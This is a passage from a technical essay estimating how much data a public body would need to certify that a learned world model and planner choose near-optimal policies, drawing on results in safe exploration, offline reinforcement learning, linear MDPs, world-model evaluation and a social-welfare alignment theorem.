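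The method builds on an idea that Kaufmann and colleagues use without a safety limit. Their learner computes how wrong its model could be about the value of each action, then follows the policy for which that possible error is largest. It stops once the possible error from the starting state is below ε/2. Huang and colleagues restrict the search to policies whose estimated harm, plus the possible error in that estimate, is below ξ. At first the errors are so large that even the baseline doesn't meet this condition, so the learner repeats the baseline. As the estimates improve, other policies meet the condition and the learner can include them in the search.

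Their title is true only if the safety margins count as constants. Suppose that welfare and harm over a 20-year term are each scored from 0 to 1, and the tolerance is 0.05. Without a safety limit, the bound is HS²A/ε², or 8 × 10¹⁰ terms for the public body. With one, it is

(HS²A/ζ²) × (1/ε² + 1/b²),

where ζ is the constraint margin, the gap between the limit and the safest policy's harm. If ξ is 0.1, the safest policy does no harm and the baseline's expected harm is 0.05, the bound rises to 1.6 × 10¹³ terms, 200 times as many. Harm cannot be negative, so ζ can never exceed ξ. A limit of 0.01 therefore multiplies the bound by at least 10,000. If the body also wants to set a new limit on harm after it has gathered the data, the margin under that new limit adds another factor.

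The guarantee is also weaker than the word "safe" suggests, because it limits only expected harm. If the baseline policy has an expected harm of 0.05 and the limit is 0.1, then with a probability of up to about 5.2%, or in about one term in 19, the learner may choose to run a policy that is certain to cause the worst possible harm. The expected harm is then 0.948 × 0.05 + 0.052 × 1 = 0.0994, just within the limit. The proof relies on such mixtures, because the learner finds out about a dangerous policy by running it with a probability small enough to keep the mixture in the safe set.

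Huang and colleagues have engineering in mind, where a rule-based driving system or an expert's settings for a mobile network may have a long record of safe operation. A government's natural baseline is its current practice, but it seldom knows by what margin that practice is safe. After 75 years without a crisis, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the annual risk was below about 4%. At a 4% annual risk, the chance of at least one crisis over a 20-year term is 56%.

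### Learning from records

Records avoid new experiments, but what the body can learn from them depends on their coverage. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient,

C* = the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of d*(s,a)/μ(s,a),

where d* is the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in a pair and μ is that pair's share of the records. If the records come from the best policy itself, C* is 1. If the best policy spends 1% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.001% of the records, C* is at least 1,000. If the pair is missing, C* is infinite.

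In 2022, Gen Li, Laixi Shi and three co-authors proved that about SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) recorded transitions are enough to find a policy whose average value over the starting states is within ε of the best. They also proved that no method can manage with fewer in the hardest worlds, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The public body would need 4 million times C* transitions. If past governments tried all ten actions equally often in the states that matter, C* is about 10 and the public body would need 40 million, the same as under sampling access. If they took the best action only once in 1,000 times, it would need 4 billion. With 15,000 records, which 200 countries might supply over 75 years, the smallest tolerance anyone could claim is about 8.2 on a scale of 10, even if C* were 1.

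C* can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. Suppose a reform succeeds only if the government picks the one right action out of ten every year for ten years, and any wrong action sends the reform back to the start. If past governments chose at random, one ten-year stretch in ten billion contains the whole reform. A learner that chose its own actions could find the right ones a year at a time, in about 100 attempts at most. Chenjun Xiao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this gap is general. Even with the best possible fixed rule for collecting data, the number of episodes needed can grow as the number of actions raised to the power of the episode's length, up to a limit set by the number of states.

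If an action never appears in the records, no number of records is enough to guarantee a decision within the tolerance. Suppose that current practice is worth 5 and an untried tax is worth 10 in one possible world and 0 in another. The records look the same in both worlds. If a body adopts the tax with probability q, its expected loss compared with the best choice is 5(1−q) in the first world and 5q in the second. In at least one of them it therefore loses 2.5 or more, which is at least five times its tolerance of 0.5.

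The standard remedy is pessimism, the reverse of R-MAX's optimism. The planner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated value and picks the policy with the highest remainder. Suppose the records contain action A 10,000 times, with an estimated value of 7.0, and action B four times, with an estimate of 8.5. The average of n independent values between 0 and 10 has a standard error of at most 5/√n, so an allowance of two standard errors is at most 0.1 for A and 5 for B. With these allowances, the remainders are 6.9 and 3.5, so the planner chooses A.

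Write b(π) for the allowance for policy π, V̂ for estimated value, and π̂ for the policy that the planner picks. If the allowances are large enough to cover the true errors, then

V^π̂ ≥ V̂^π̂ − b(π̂) ≥ V̂^π* − b(π*) ≥ V^π* − 2b(π*).

The first and last steps hold because no estimate is off by more than its allowance, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest remainder. The loss depends only on how well the records cover the best policy. The records may cover other policies badly, because the planner chooses a policy with a large allowance only if its estimate is high enough to make up for it.

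The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*. An organization whose records cover current practice well, but little else, can therefore still prove that its new policy is not much worse than current practice. This guarantee is weaker than one of being close to the best policy, but historical records are much more likely to support it.

### A cause that the records omit

The bounds for recorded data assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose the records describe 1,000 slow-growth years. In half of them, a severe recession was coming, and ministers knew this from private briefings missing from the data.

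| | Recovery without a stimulus | Recovery with a stimulus | How often ministers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe years | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Mild years | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A stimulus helps in both kinds of year. If the government always used one, the country would recover in 65% of slow-growth years, compared with 50% if it never did. In the records, however, recovery followed 45% of the stimulus years (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90%) and 74% of the others. A model built by counting outcomes in these records therefore predicts that a stimulus lowers the chance of recovery by 29 percentage points, although a stimulus raises it by 15 points.

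A million such years would only make the same two percentages more precise. The L1 error for the stimulus would stay at 0.4, about 70 times what the public body's tolerance allows. Pessimism does not help, because its allowance covers only random error and shrinks as the records grow, so the planner becomes increasingly confident in the wrong action.

The body can remove the bias by recording what ministers knew, or by finding cases in which something close to chance decided who got the stimulus. If it can do neither, it can still use the records to calculate a range for the recovery rate with and without a stimulus, without further assumptions. Half the years had a stimulus, and 45% of those ended in recovery. In the other half, a stimulus might have worked always or never. The true recovery rate with a stimulus is therefore between 22.5% and 72.5%, and by the same reasoning the rate without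 one is between 37% and 87%. The ranges overlap, so the records alone cannot show whether a stimulus helps.

### One society, observed once a year

A country that makes one decision a year for 75 years visits at most 75 of the 10,000 state-action pairs. Adding data from other countries helps less than it would if the countries were independent, because shocks such as oil price changes and pandemics hit many of them together. If the outcomes of any two countries in the same year have a correlation of 0.1, then 200 countries give as much information about an average as about 9.6 independent ones (200/(1 + 199 × 0.1)), and adding more countries can never raise that figure above 10.

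The world also changes over time. Suppose that an action's chance of success changes by up to 0.01 a year, and the body estimates it from the last w years, with one trial a year. A longer window reduces the random error, which is at most 0.5/√w, but the older data add an error of up to about 0.01 × w/2. The sum of the two errors is smallest, at about 0.2, when the window is about 14 years. Cutting the yearly change to a tenth only about halves this error, because the error falls with the cube root of the yearly change. The error would fall to 0.0028, the body's limit for a single probability, only if the yearly change were below 3 in 100 million and the window were about 70,000 years long.

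The same cube root appears in guarantees for learners in changing decision processes. Weichao Mao and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner that regularly restarts and forgets old data has an average yearly shortfall of order H(SAd)^(1/3), where d is the average yearly change in rewards and transition probabilities. With 20-year episodes and 10,000 pairs, this bound is below 1, the most anyone can lose in a year, only if d is below about 1 in 80 million. The theorem guarantees that a learner can keep up with slow change in a small world, but it is uninformative for the public body.

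### When people respond to the policy

Newer data help against ordinary drift, but not against changes caused by the body's own policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models that governments used to choose between policies. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another. For example, records of rare, unannounced tax amnesties may show that they bring in overdue tax at little cost. If the government adopts a rule of granting one whenever arrears are high, some people will stop paying on time and wait for the next amnesty.

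The next state then depends on the policy as well as on the state and action, so p(s'|s,a) becomes p(s'|s,a,π). Even if the probabilities under the old policy are known exactly, they do not determine those under the new one. Lucas proposed modelling the things that a change of policy does not affect, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them, and deriving people's behaviour from those. The forecast then depends on an economic theory, and a guarantee based on the number of samples does not cover errors in that theory.

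Another response is to adopt a policy, observe how people react, and adjust it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this process in 2020 under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. Suppose a government sizes a rescue fund to cover the number of bank failures it expects, and banks take more risks when the fund is larger. If there are 10 failures without a fund, and each rescue the fund could cover adds half a failure, the government will prepare for 10 failures, then 15, then 17.5, and then closer and closer to 20. A fund sized for 20 failures leads to 20 failures, so that forecast is correct. If each rescue added 1.2 failures instead, the numbers would grow without limit.

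Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles in this way when people's response is weak enough. The resulting policy is stable, meaning it is best for the conditions it creates, but it may be far from the best policy overall. In the example, a government that cared about the number of failures might do better with a small fund and 12 failures than with a large fund and 20. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues extended the approach to sequential decisions in 2023. They proved that retraining converges if rewards and transitions change only slightly when the policy does and the planner includes a penalty that keeps it from switching abruptly between actions. Each round needs new data from people living under the latest policy, so the body has to meet the sample count again each time. It also needs separate evidence that the response is weak.

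### Checks on a data set

The body should list the pairs that its proposed policy would use and count the records for each, because the total number of records is not very informative by itself. If a pair has no records, the body cannot give a guarantee for that policy unless it can show that the policy would reach the pair too rarely to matter. If the records come from many countries, the body should estimate how strongly their outcomes are correlated and use the equivalent number of independent records.

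The body should then ask the people who made the recorded decisions what they knew at the time. Any information that influenced their decisions but is missing from the data could be a hidden common cause. If the data include this information for some years, the body can use those years to estimate an action's effect with and without adjusting for it. A large difference between the two estimates is a warning that estimates for the other years may be unreliable.

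The body can check for drift by fitting its model to the earlier years and testing it on the later ones. This test is weak when there are few later years. With ten trials of an action, the observed success rate can differ from a correct forecast of 50% by about 32 percentage points through chance alone, so the test would miss most errors that matter given the body's tolerance.

A test on later years also doesn't measure how people would respond to a new policy if the old one was still in force in those years. The body needs a past reform of similar size to test that. It can fit the model to the years before the reform, enter the new rules, and compare the forecast with what happened. If the records contain no such reform, any sample count derived from them applies only while people behave as they did under the old policy.

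## When the world is too large to list

The sample counts so far grow at least in proportion to the number of states, which the public body set at 1,000. A fuller description of a country would have many more. With 30 indicators, each rounded to ten levels, there are 10^30 states, and at 4,000 samples per state-action pair the body would need 4 × 10^34 samples. Almost none of those states will ever occur, and few will occur twice. To learn anything about a new state, the body has to assume that it resembles states already in the data. (The planner that builds a tree of possible futures avoids this assumption, but it is practical only for short horizons.)

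### Replacing states with features

The assumption that researchers understand best is linear. Wang, Yan and Fan (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model*, describe each state-action pair by K known numbers, its features φ₁ to φ_K, and assume that

p(s'|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)ψ₁(s') + … + φ_K(s,a)ψ_K(s'),

where the functions ψ are unknown but the same for every pair. They also assume that there are K "anchor" pairs, and that the features of every other pair are a weighted average of the anchors' features. The next-state probabilities of that pair are then the same weighted average of the anchors' probabilities. For example, a medium tax cut might lie halfway between no cut and a large one. If a recession follows no cut 10% of the time and a large cut 20% of the time, it must follow a medium cut 15% of the time.

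The public body therefore only has to sample the anchors. It counts what follows each one, fills in all other pairs by averaging, and plans in the resulting model. Wang and colleagues prove that this takes about K/((1−γ)³ε²) samples in total, which is the earlier count with K in place of the number of pairs. With 20 features, it needs 80,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, whether the country has 1,000 states or 10^30.

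Much of this saving comes from the anchors. Liu and colleagues also use linear features in their bounds for limits on harm, but without anchors. Their method samples a small set of pairs chosen to cover the feature space well. The features of other pairs may still lie outside the range of that set, and predicting those pairs can magnify the errors in the sample. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound for this setting of order K²/((1−γ)³ε²), or 1.6 million samples for 20 features.

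Both counts also require the right features to be known already. In practice a neural network often learns them from data, and the 80,000 samples do not include that training data.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Real transition probabilities are unlikely to be exactly linear in any short list of features. Let ξ be the largest L1 distance, over all pairs, between the true probabilities and the closest linear model. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most

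ε + 22ξ/(1−γ)²,

if the planner solves its model exactly. More samples reduce ε but leave the second term unchanged. For the public body that term is 2,200ξ, so keeping it to half the tolerance requires a ξ of about 0.0001.

The constant 22 is larger than it needs to be when data are unlimited. The model is then exactly right about the anchors, and its L1 error elsewhere is at most 2ξ, with one ξ from the anchors' deviation from the linear model and one from the other pair's. By the doubled simulation lemma, the loss is at most 90 × 2ξ = 180ξ. The body could then accept a ξ of up to 0.0028, but at that limit the error from wrongly assuming a linear model would use up the whole tolerance and leave no room for random error.

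An example shows how the floor arises. Suppose the anchors are "no reform" and "full reform" of the banks, and each brings welfare of 0.95 a year with no risk of collapse. A half reform brings welfare of 1 a year, and its features are the average of the other two. The model therefore predicts no risk for it either, which gives it a value of 10, against 9.5 for each anchor. But a half reform leaves some banks unsupervised and carries a 2% annual risk of permanent collapse, so it is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98) = 8.5. The body chooses it and loses about 1.0, twice its tolerance. No number of extra samples of the anchors would help, because the risk exists only in a pair that the method never samples.

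The same kind of floor appears in learners that gather data as they go. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives a bound in which the wrong assumption adds a fixed loss to every episode. The paper notes that this loss is unavoidable in general, since even an ideal learner that needs no data would have it.

For a guarantee, the body must also know how large ξ is. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) treats the simpler problem of choosing between options with noisy payoffs and no later consequences. It finds that knowing the payoffs are roughly linear, without a limit on how far they deviate from linearity, is effectively the same as knowing nothing about their structure. The body cannot determine that limit from the anchor data. It could sample other pairs at random and compare them with the model.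 If 300 such pairs were all close enough, it would have 95% confidence that at most 1% of all pairs are not. But ξ is the maximum over every pair, and that 1% could include the half reform.

### When only the values are simple

A planner needs to know how good each action is. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that if the transitions are unrestricted, having these values be nearly linear in the features is not enough to guarantee sample-efficient learning.

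The construction is a tree in which the decision-maker goes left or right every year, so after 20 years there are about a million possible end points. Exactly one gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. Without further information, the only way to find the reward is to try the end points one by one.

Du and colleagues then add features that look helpful. They give each state a list of d numbers, treated as an arrow of length 1 in d dimensions, and choose the arrows so that any two are nearly at right angles. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of such arrows. In 1,000 dimensions, two random arrows typically have an inner product (a measure of overlap, which is 1 for identical arrows) of only about 0.03. In any given year, only one state lies on the path to the reward. A linear function whose weights equal that state's arrow gives 1 for that state and nearly 0 for all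 others, which almost exactly matches the true values. So a good linear function exists, but writing it down requires already knowing where the reward is.

The resulting lower bound on the number of attempts is of order

min( S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) ),

where H is the number of decisions and δ is the error of the linear approximation. It holds even if the learner has sampling access and knows every transition probability, so that only the rewards are unknown. Its constants matter, though. With 1,000 features and a δ of 0.1, the last term is about 2, and the theorem rules out nothing. That term reaches a million at about 22,000 features. Du and colleagues point out that neural networks often have very many features in their last layer, and that in their tree almost any choice of features, even a random one, produces the difficulty.

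Du and colleagues prove the same kind of exponential bound for models in which each single transition probability is linear to within δ. With a million possible next states, this condition is weak, because most of the probabilities are close to zero anyway. If the L1 error of the whole distribution is small, the exponential bound no longer applies, and they cite methods that need only a moderate number of samples.

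An earlier paper left open what happens when the optimal action values are exactly linear in the features. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed that the number of samples a planner with sampling access needs can still grow exponentially with either the number of features or the horizon.

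In their construction, each state offers a very large set of actions with nearly perpendicular features, and one of these is the best, but the planner doesn't know which. It could look for the best action by trying actions at the last stage, where the rewards are, but the rewards are random and the best action's advantage there is exponentially small. The advantage is greatest at the start, where the decision matters, and shrinks with each stage. If it began at 1 and halved at each of 20 stages, it would shrink to about one in a million, and detecting it in random yes-or-no rewards would take about 10^12 trials. Otherwise, the planner would have to guess the best action from exponentially many.

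A clear difference between the best action and the rest solves the problem when the learner has sampling access, according to the results that Du and colleagues collect. It is not enough for a learner that can only act and observe. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) constructs hard cases for such a learner in which every wrong action is worse than the best one by at least 1/24.

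A stronger assumption, that the values of every policy are linear to within an error of ε' and not only those of the best one, avoids the need for exponentially many samples. Weisz and colleagues report that known methods then need only polynomially many, provided that the planner accepts a loss of about √d × ε'. Asking for a loss close to ε' makes the number exponential again. With 100 features, and ignoring the horizon and constants, the public body's tolerance of 0.5 would require values that are linear to within 0.05 everywhere. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) explains that this is harder than ordinary prediction, where a small average error can be enough, because finding the best action requires every estimate to be accurate. It also proves that for some smooth, one-dimensional problems with data gathered in advance, the multiplier on ε' grows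 only logarithmically instead of like √d.

### What researchers have measured in neural world models

Current systems use large neural networks trained to predict what comes next, rather than short lists of hand-picked features. The evidence for the accuracy of these world models is mixed, and nobody knows how far such a network is from the truth in the state where it is least accurate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is itself ambiguous, since people apply it to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators.

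Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the Dreamer systems, which learn a compressed model of an environment and train a policy on sequences the model generates. The third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its generated sequences were only 15 steps long, which limits how far errors can build up. The main results were the policies' scores in the real tasks, and a high score shows that the model was good enough for that policy in those tasks. For the fourth version, also from 2025, the researchers tested the model more directly by having a person play the video game Minecraft inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks.

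Interactive video models generate a picture, accept a command from the user, and generate the next picture. In August 2025, Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which runs at 24 frames a second and, according to the company, stays consistent for a few minutes. The announcement gave no error rate. In 2024, Dani Valevski and colleagues had published measurements for GameNGen, a model that reproduces the shooting game Doom at 20 frames a second. Its Fréchet video distance, a score of how much generated clips differ statistically from real ones, rose from 114 for clips of 16 frames to 186 for clips of 32. Human raters who compared a real clip with a generated one picked out the real one 58% of the time for clips of 1.6 seconds and 60% for clips of 3.2 seconds, where guessing would give 50%. When the model was not trained to correct noisy input, the picture deteriorated after 20 to 30 frames.

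Robotics researchers use video models to predict how well a policy will perform, which is closer to what a certifier wants. In late 2025, a Google DeepMind team compared predictions from its video model Veo with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model predicted fairly well which versions would do better than others. That helps in choosing between policies, but a safety limit requires the actual failure rate. If the team spread its trials evenly, each combination of version and task had about 40, enough to estimate a success rate near 50% only to within about 15 percentage points.

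None of these measurements gives the bound on worst-case error that the theorems require. They are averages over test cases that resemble the training data, and most of them score pictures or task results instead of probabilities. Even when a model outputs probabilities, its average prediction loss on new data is the sum of its KL divergence from the truth and the randomness of the environment. Nobody knows how large that randomness is for a real environment, so a falling loss shows that the model is improving but not how much divergence remains.

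The more steps a guarantee covers, the smaller the error it allows at each step. One minute at 24 frames a second is 1,440 steps. If the model misplaced 0.1% of the probability at each step, the guaranteed overlap between its predictions and the real distribution after a minute would be 0.999^1440, or 24%. To guarantee 95%, the error per step would have to be below about 1 in 28,000. Real errors often matter less than this, since a wrongly drawn cloud may not change what happens next, but a guarantee can't be based on that without evidence.

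### Good predictions from a wrong map

A model can also predict almost perfectly without having learned how the world works. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with language-model-style networks trained on taxi routes in New York City. The networks proposed a legal next turn nearly every time. The researchers then tested whether they had learned the street map. A network that has learned the map should treat the same turns as possible after any two routes that end at the same junction, and should be able to distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The networks often failed these tests, and the map the researchers reconstructed from their output contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

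In 2025, Vafa and other co-authors trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

When a public body adopts a new policy, it moves the country away from the conditions that produced the data, much as a closed street forces drivers off their usual routes. A model's accuracy under the usual conditions is then a poor guide to what will happen. Both studies show that high accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence that a network has recovered the true structure, but neither shows that networks can never recover it.

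### Whether doing without a model avoids the cost

A system can also learn which actions work well without predicting the next state. The lower bounds for the hardest worlds apply to every method, including these "model-free" ones, and some model-free methods need more data than planning in a model does. With the linear features described above, Wang and colleagues show that Q-learning, the standard model-free method, takes about K/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples to estimate all action values to within ε, and that Q-learning's dependence on the horizon cannot be improved. With 20 features, that is 800,000 samples for the public body, ten times the figure for planning in a model.

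Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, go further. They prove that an agent which is good at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, whether or not anyone built one into it. A goal here is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if, for each goal, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. (This δ is the agent's failure rate, not the failure probability of a PAC guarantee.) Anyone who can question the agent can then work out every transition probability p with an error of at most

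√( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The proof estimates the chance p that an action in some state leads to a particular next state by giving the agent a goal it can reach in two ways. If the agent starts with move A, it succeeds if that next state follows at most k times in n tries of the action. If it starts with move B, it succeeds if that state follows more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so its first move shows whether p is high enough to make more than k successes likely. If p is 0.3 and there are 100 tries, the agent switches from B to A when k reaches about 30. Repeating the test with different values of k locates p without any new data from the world.

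The accuracy this implies depends on how demanding the goals are. To meet the public body's tolerance, the estimate of a probability of one half must be within 0.0028 of the true value. With a failure rate of 10%, the bound guarantees this only for an agent that is competent at goals with about 71,000 sub-goals. Rare events are even harder to estimate. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a perfect agent at a depth of 1,000, the bound permits an error of 0.00045, more than four times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues say that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn such transitions, which may be the most important ones for a safety guarantee.

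The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes any permanent collapse. It also requires the agent to be competent at many different goals. A system that pursues one fixed welfare score can do well with a much poorer model, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not contain any information about the transition probabilities if its goals all concern the next step.

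In one experiment, researchers trained agents on random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then extracted the agents' world models. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The average error of the extracted models still fell roughly as the inverse square root of the goal depth that the agent could handle. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a similar result for agents trained on only four goals with a simulated robot arm. The agents that collected more reward tended to have more accurate internal models.

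Several replies change the assumptions:

- Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to worlds that they cannot fully observe, provided that the failure rate is below one half. He also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough.
- *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average failure. The recovered model covers the effects of actions, but not what would have happened in a particular past case if someone had acted differently.
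- Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that any imperfect agent of a certain kind, one that looks only at its goal and the current state, will fall below every fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even if the agent can observe nothing. In his proof, the agent can reach its goals by moving at random, so its only real decision is which bet to take at the start. It could even reach a goal without noticing. He adds that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the hidden state, and that it may fail if reaching a goal later counts for less. Both conditions apply to governments, which judge results by published statistics and discount the future.

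The objection by Lu and colleagues weakens one implication of the original theorem, that even a poor agent must have a nearly perfect model if its goals are long enough. The objection is consistent with the theorem itself, which fixes the depth n in advance. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its sub-goals completes a sequence of 100 only 37% of the time, and much longer ones almost never, so its failure rate rises with n instead of staying fixed. Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. Their bound on the error is 0.008, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem, for a transition probability of one half, 100 tries and a failure rate of 1%. However, their algorithm checks the agent against the true transition probability, which it takes as an input, and a certifier who already knew that probability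 would not need the agent's estimate of it.

Richens and colleagues see their theorem as good news for safety because it could provide a way to extract a checkable model from an agent that outperforms human forecasters. The extraction is easy, but the certifier must first know that the agent is competent at long and varied goals, and the only direct way to find out is to let it try them in the real world. The theorem therefore shows that a very capable agent has already learned an accurate model from its own training data, but it does not give a certifier who lacks such data a less data-intensive way to establish accuracy.

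### What a certifier can test

A certifier can still learn a lot about a large model, starting with whether it is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. The certifier should test this on interventions that the developers kept out of the training data, such as reforms in some regions, not just on later years under the same policy. The certifier should also test each type of action separately. Suppose a model gives every region a 20% risk of rising unemployment, while the true risk is 10% with a training subsidy and 30% without one. If half the regions have the subsidy, the model is perfectly calibrated overall but useless for deciding whether to pay the subsidy.

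Calibration tests can find large errors but not the small ones that the theorems rule out. Checking a probability near one half to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials, while checking it to within 0.28 points, the public body's limit, takes about 120,000.

The certifier should then measure the error after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and compare it with that of a simple forecast, such as one that assumes nothing will change. If the state description includes everything relevant and the model's error is similar everywhere, the total variation error after ten steps should be at most about ten times the one-step error. A faster increase means either that the model's own forecasts lead it into states where it is less accurate, or that the state leaves out something from the past that still matters. In both cases, a low one-step error does not justify relying on the model for a 20-year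 plan.

The developers need to test separately how the model behaves outside its training range. They can leave out the worst recessions, train on the rest, and see whether the model predicts the missing ones, or at least becomes less confident when it reaches them. They can also train several networks on the same data and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because similar networks trained on the same records may make the same mistake. If a model makes no serious error in 60 such tests on independent shocks, the certifier can conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5% of shocks of that kind. If all 60 were recessions, the certifier can't conclude anything about how the model would perform in a war.

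## A worked case: proving a government policy close to the best

Berdoz and Wattenhofer require a model used to run a government to be accurate in every state, which tests on a few dozen past shocks cannot show. They presented their theorem at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. In their slides, a government predicts how each course of action would change society and selects the one that brings the highest welfare. Here a world model makes the predictions and a planner makes the selection. The theorem gives the accuracy the model needs for the planner's choices to be provably close to the best.

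### Welfare from individual utilities

Their social Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process in which the reward comes from people's own ratings. Society has N members, and member i gives each state s a utility u_i(s) between U_min and U_max. The width of this range is ΔU. A power mean combines the utilities into one welfare score:

W_q(s) = ( (u₁(s)^q + … + u_N(s)^q) / N )^(1/q).

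The number q sets how much weight the worst-off get. At q = 1, welfare is the average utility, which is the utilitarian rule. At q = 0 it is the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, and at q = −∞ it is the lowest utility in society, which is the egalitarian rule. If one person has a utility of 0.9 and another 0.1, welfare is 0.5 under the utilitarian rule, 0.3 under Nash welfare and 0.1 under the egalitarian rule.

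The power mean follows from conditions on how society ranks states. The ranking must exist for every combination of utilities, put one state above another if everyone prefers it, compare two states using only the utilities in those states, and treat all members alike. If utilities can be compared between people, only power means satisfy these conditions and some further technical ones.

The reward for an action is the expected welfare of the next state, Σ p(s'|s,a)W_q(s'). An error in p̂ therefore distorts the estimate of this year's reward as well as the forecast of later years, whereas the earlier calculations assumed that the public body knew its welfare scores exactly. Berdoz and Wattenhofer allow infinitely many states but only finitely many actions, since a society can choose which decisions to delegate. They also assume that society's members and their utilities never change.

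A policy is approximately aligned if, for any given state s,

𝒲^π(s) ≥ max over π' of 𝒲^π'(s) − ε, with probability at least 1−δ,

where 𝒲 is expected discounted social welfare. This is the usual PAC promise with social welfare as the value. The probability covers the planner's random draws, including the choice of people whom it polls. The public body can use the definition as it stands, with utilities from 0 to 1 and q = 1, so that total welfare again lies between 0 and 10 and the tolerance is 0.5.

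### The accuracy that the theorem requires

The theorem states that an approximately aligned policy exists, and that a planner can compute it, if in every state-action pair

KL(p‖p̂) < ε²(1−γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²).

For the public body this is 0.25 × 10⁻⁶/8, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats. If two next states are equally likely, the model must assign each a probability between 49.9875% and 50.0125%. Checking one of these probabilities to within 0.0125 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 61 million observations.

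Rare events need just as many observations. For small errors, the KL divergence of a yes-or-no probability is roughly the squared error divided by twice the variance of a single trial, so the number of observations depends only on the limit d and is about 1.92/d. An estimate of a 1 in 10,000 risk can be off by up to 2.5% of the risk itself. That tolerance is looser in relative terms, but the event is so rare that showing the estimate is within it also takes 61 million observations.

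Learning a whole distribution takes more data. A model built by counting N transitions into S possible next states has a typical divergence of about (S−1)/(2N), as long as every next state turns up often. With 1,000 next states, the public body would need 1.6 × 10¹⁰ samples per pair, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ for all 10,000 pairs. By comparison, a near-optimal policy under sampling access needed 40 million samples, before constants and logarithms.

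A longer horizon makes the limit much smaller. If the tolerance stays at 5% of the range of total welfare, the limit is proportional to (1−γ)⁴. At γ = 0.99 it is 3 × 10⁻¹² nats, and checking a single probability takes 6 × 10¹¹ observations.

An organization that already has a model can use the formula to calculate the smallest tolerance that the theorem supports, which is √(8d)·ΔU/(1−γ)³, or 1,000 × √(8d) for the public body. A model whose even-odds probabilities are right to within one percentage point would be extraordinarily accurate for economics, but its divergence can still reach 0.0002 nats, which gives a tolerance of 40 on a scale that ends at 10. The theorem guarantees anything useful only when the divergence is below 0.0000125 nats everywhere.

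### Sparse sampling

To prove that a suitable policy exists, Berdoz and Wattenhofer construct one. They start from a planner that Kearns, Mansour and Ng designed for worlds with too many states to list (*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, 2001). The planner uses a simulator each time it has to act, instead of computing a complete policy. From the current state, it tries every action C times and records the next states. It then does the same from each of those states, and so on down to a depth of H steps.

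The planner then works back up the tree, starting with a value of zero for the states at the bottom. At each higher level, it estimates each action's value as the reward plus the discounted average value of the C states that followed, and gives each state the value of its best action. At the top, it takes the action with the highest estimate. The next year, it discards the tree and builds a new one from the country's new state.

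C does not depend on the number of states, because the planner uses the draws only to estimate averages. Uncertainty about the best action at the top of the tree comes only from errors in these averages, which shrink as C grows, and from the years below the bottom of the tree, which matter little after discounting.

Each level of the tree multiplies the number of states in it by C times the number of actions A, so the planner makes about (AC)^H calls to the simulator for a single decision. The number of calls grows exponentially with the depth H but doesn't depend on how many states the environment has.

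### Four parameters

The original planner assumes that the simulator is a perfect copy of the world and returns the exact reward. Berdoz and Wattenhofer replace the simulator with the learned model p̂, and the reward with an estimate from a poll. Their planner has four parameters:

- H is the depth of the tree.
- K is the number of next states that it draws to estimate an action's welfare in the coming year.
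- C is the number of next states that it draws to estimate the value of the later years.
- n is the number of people whom it asks to rate the states that the model generates.
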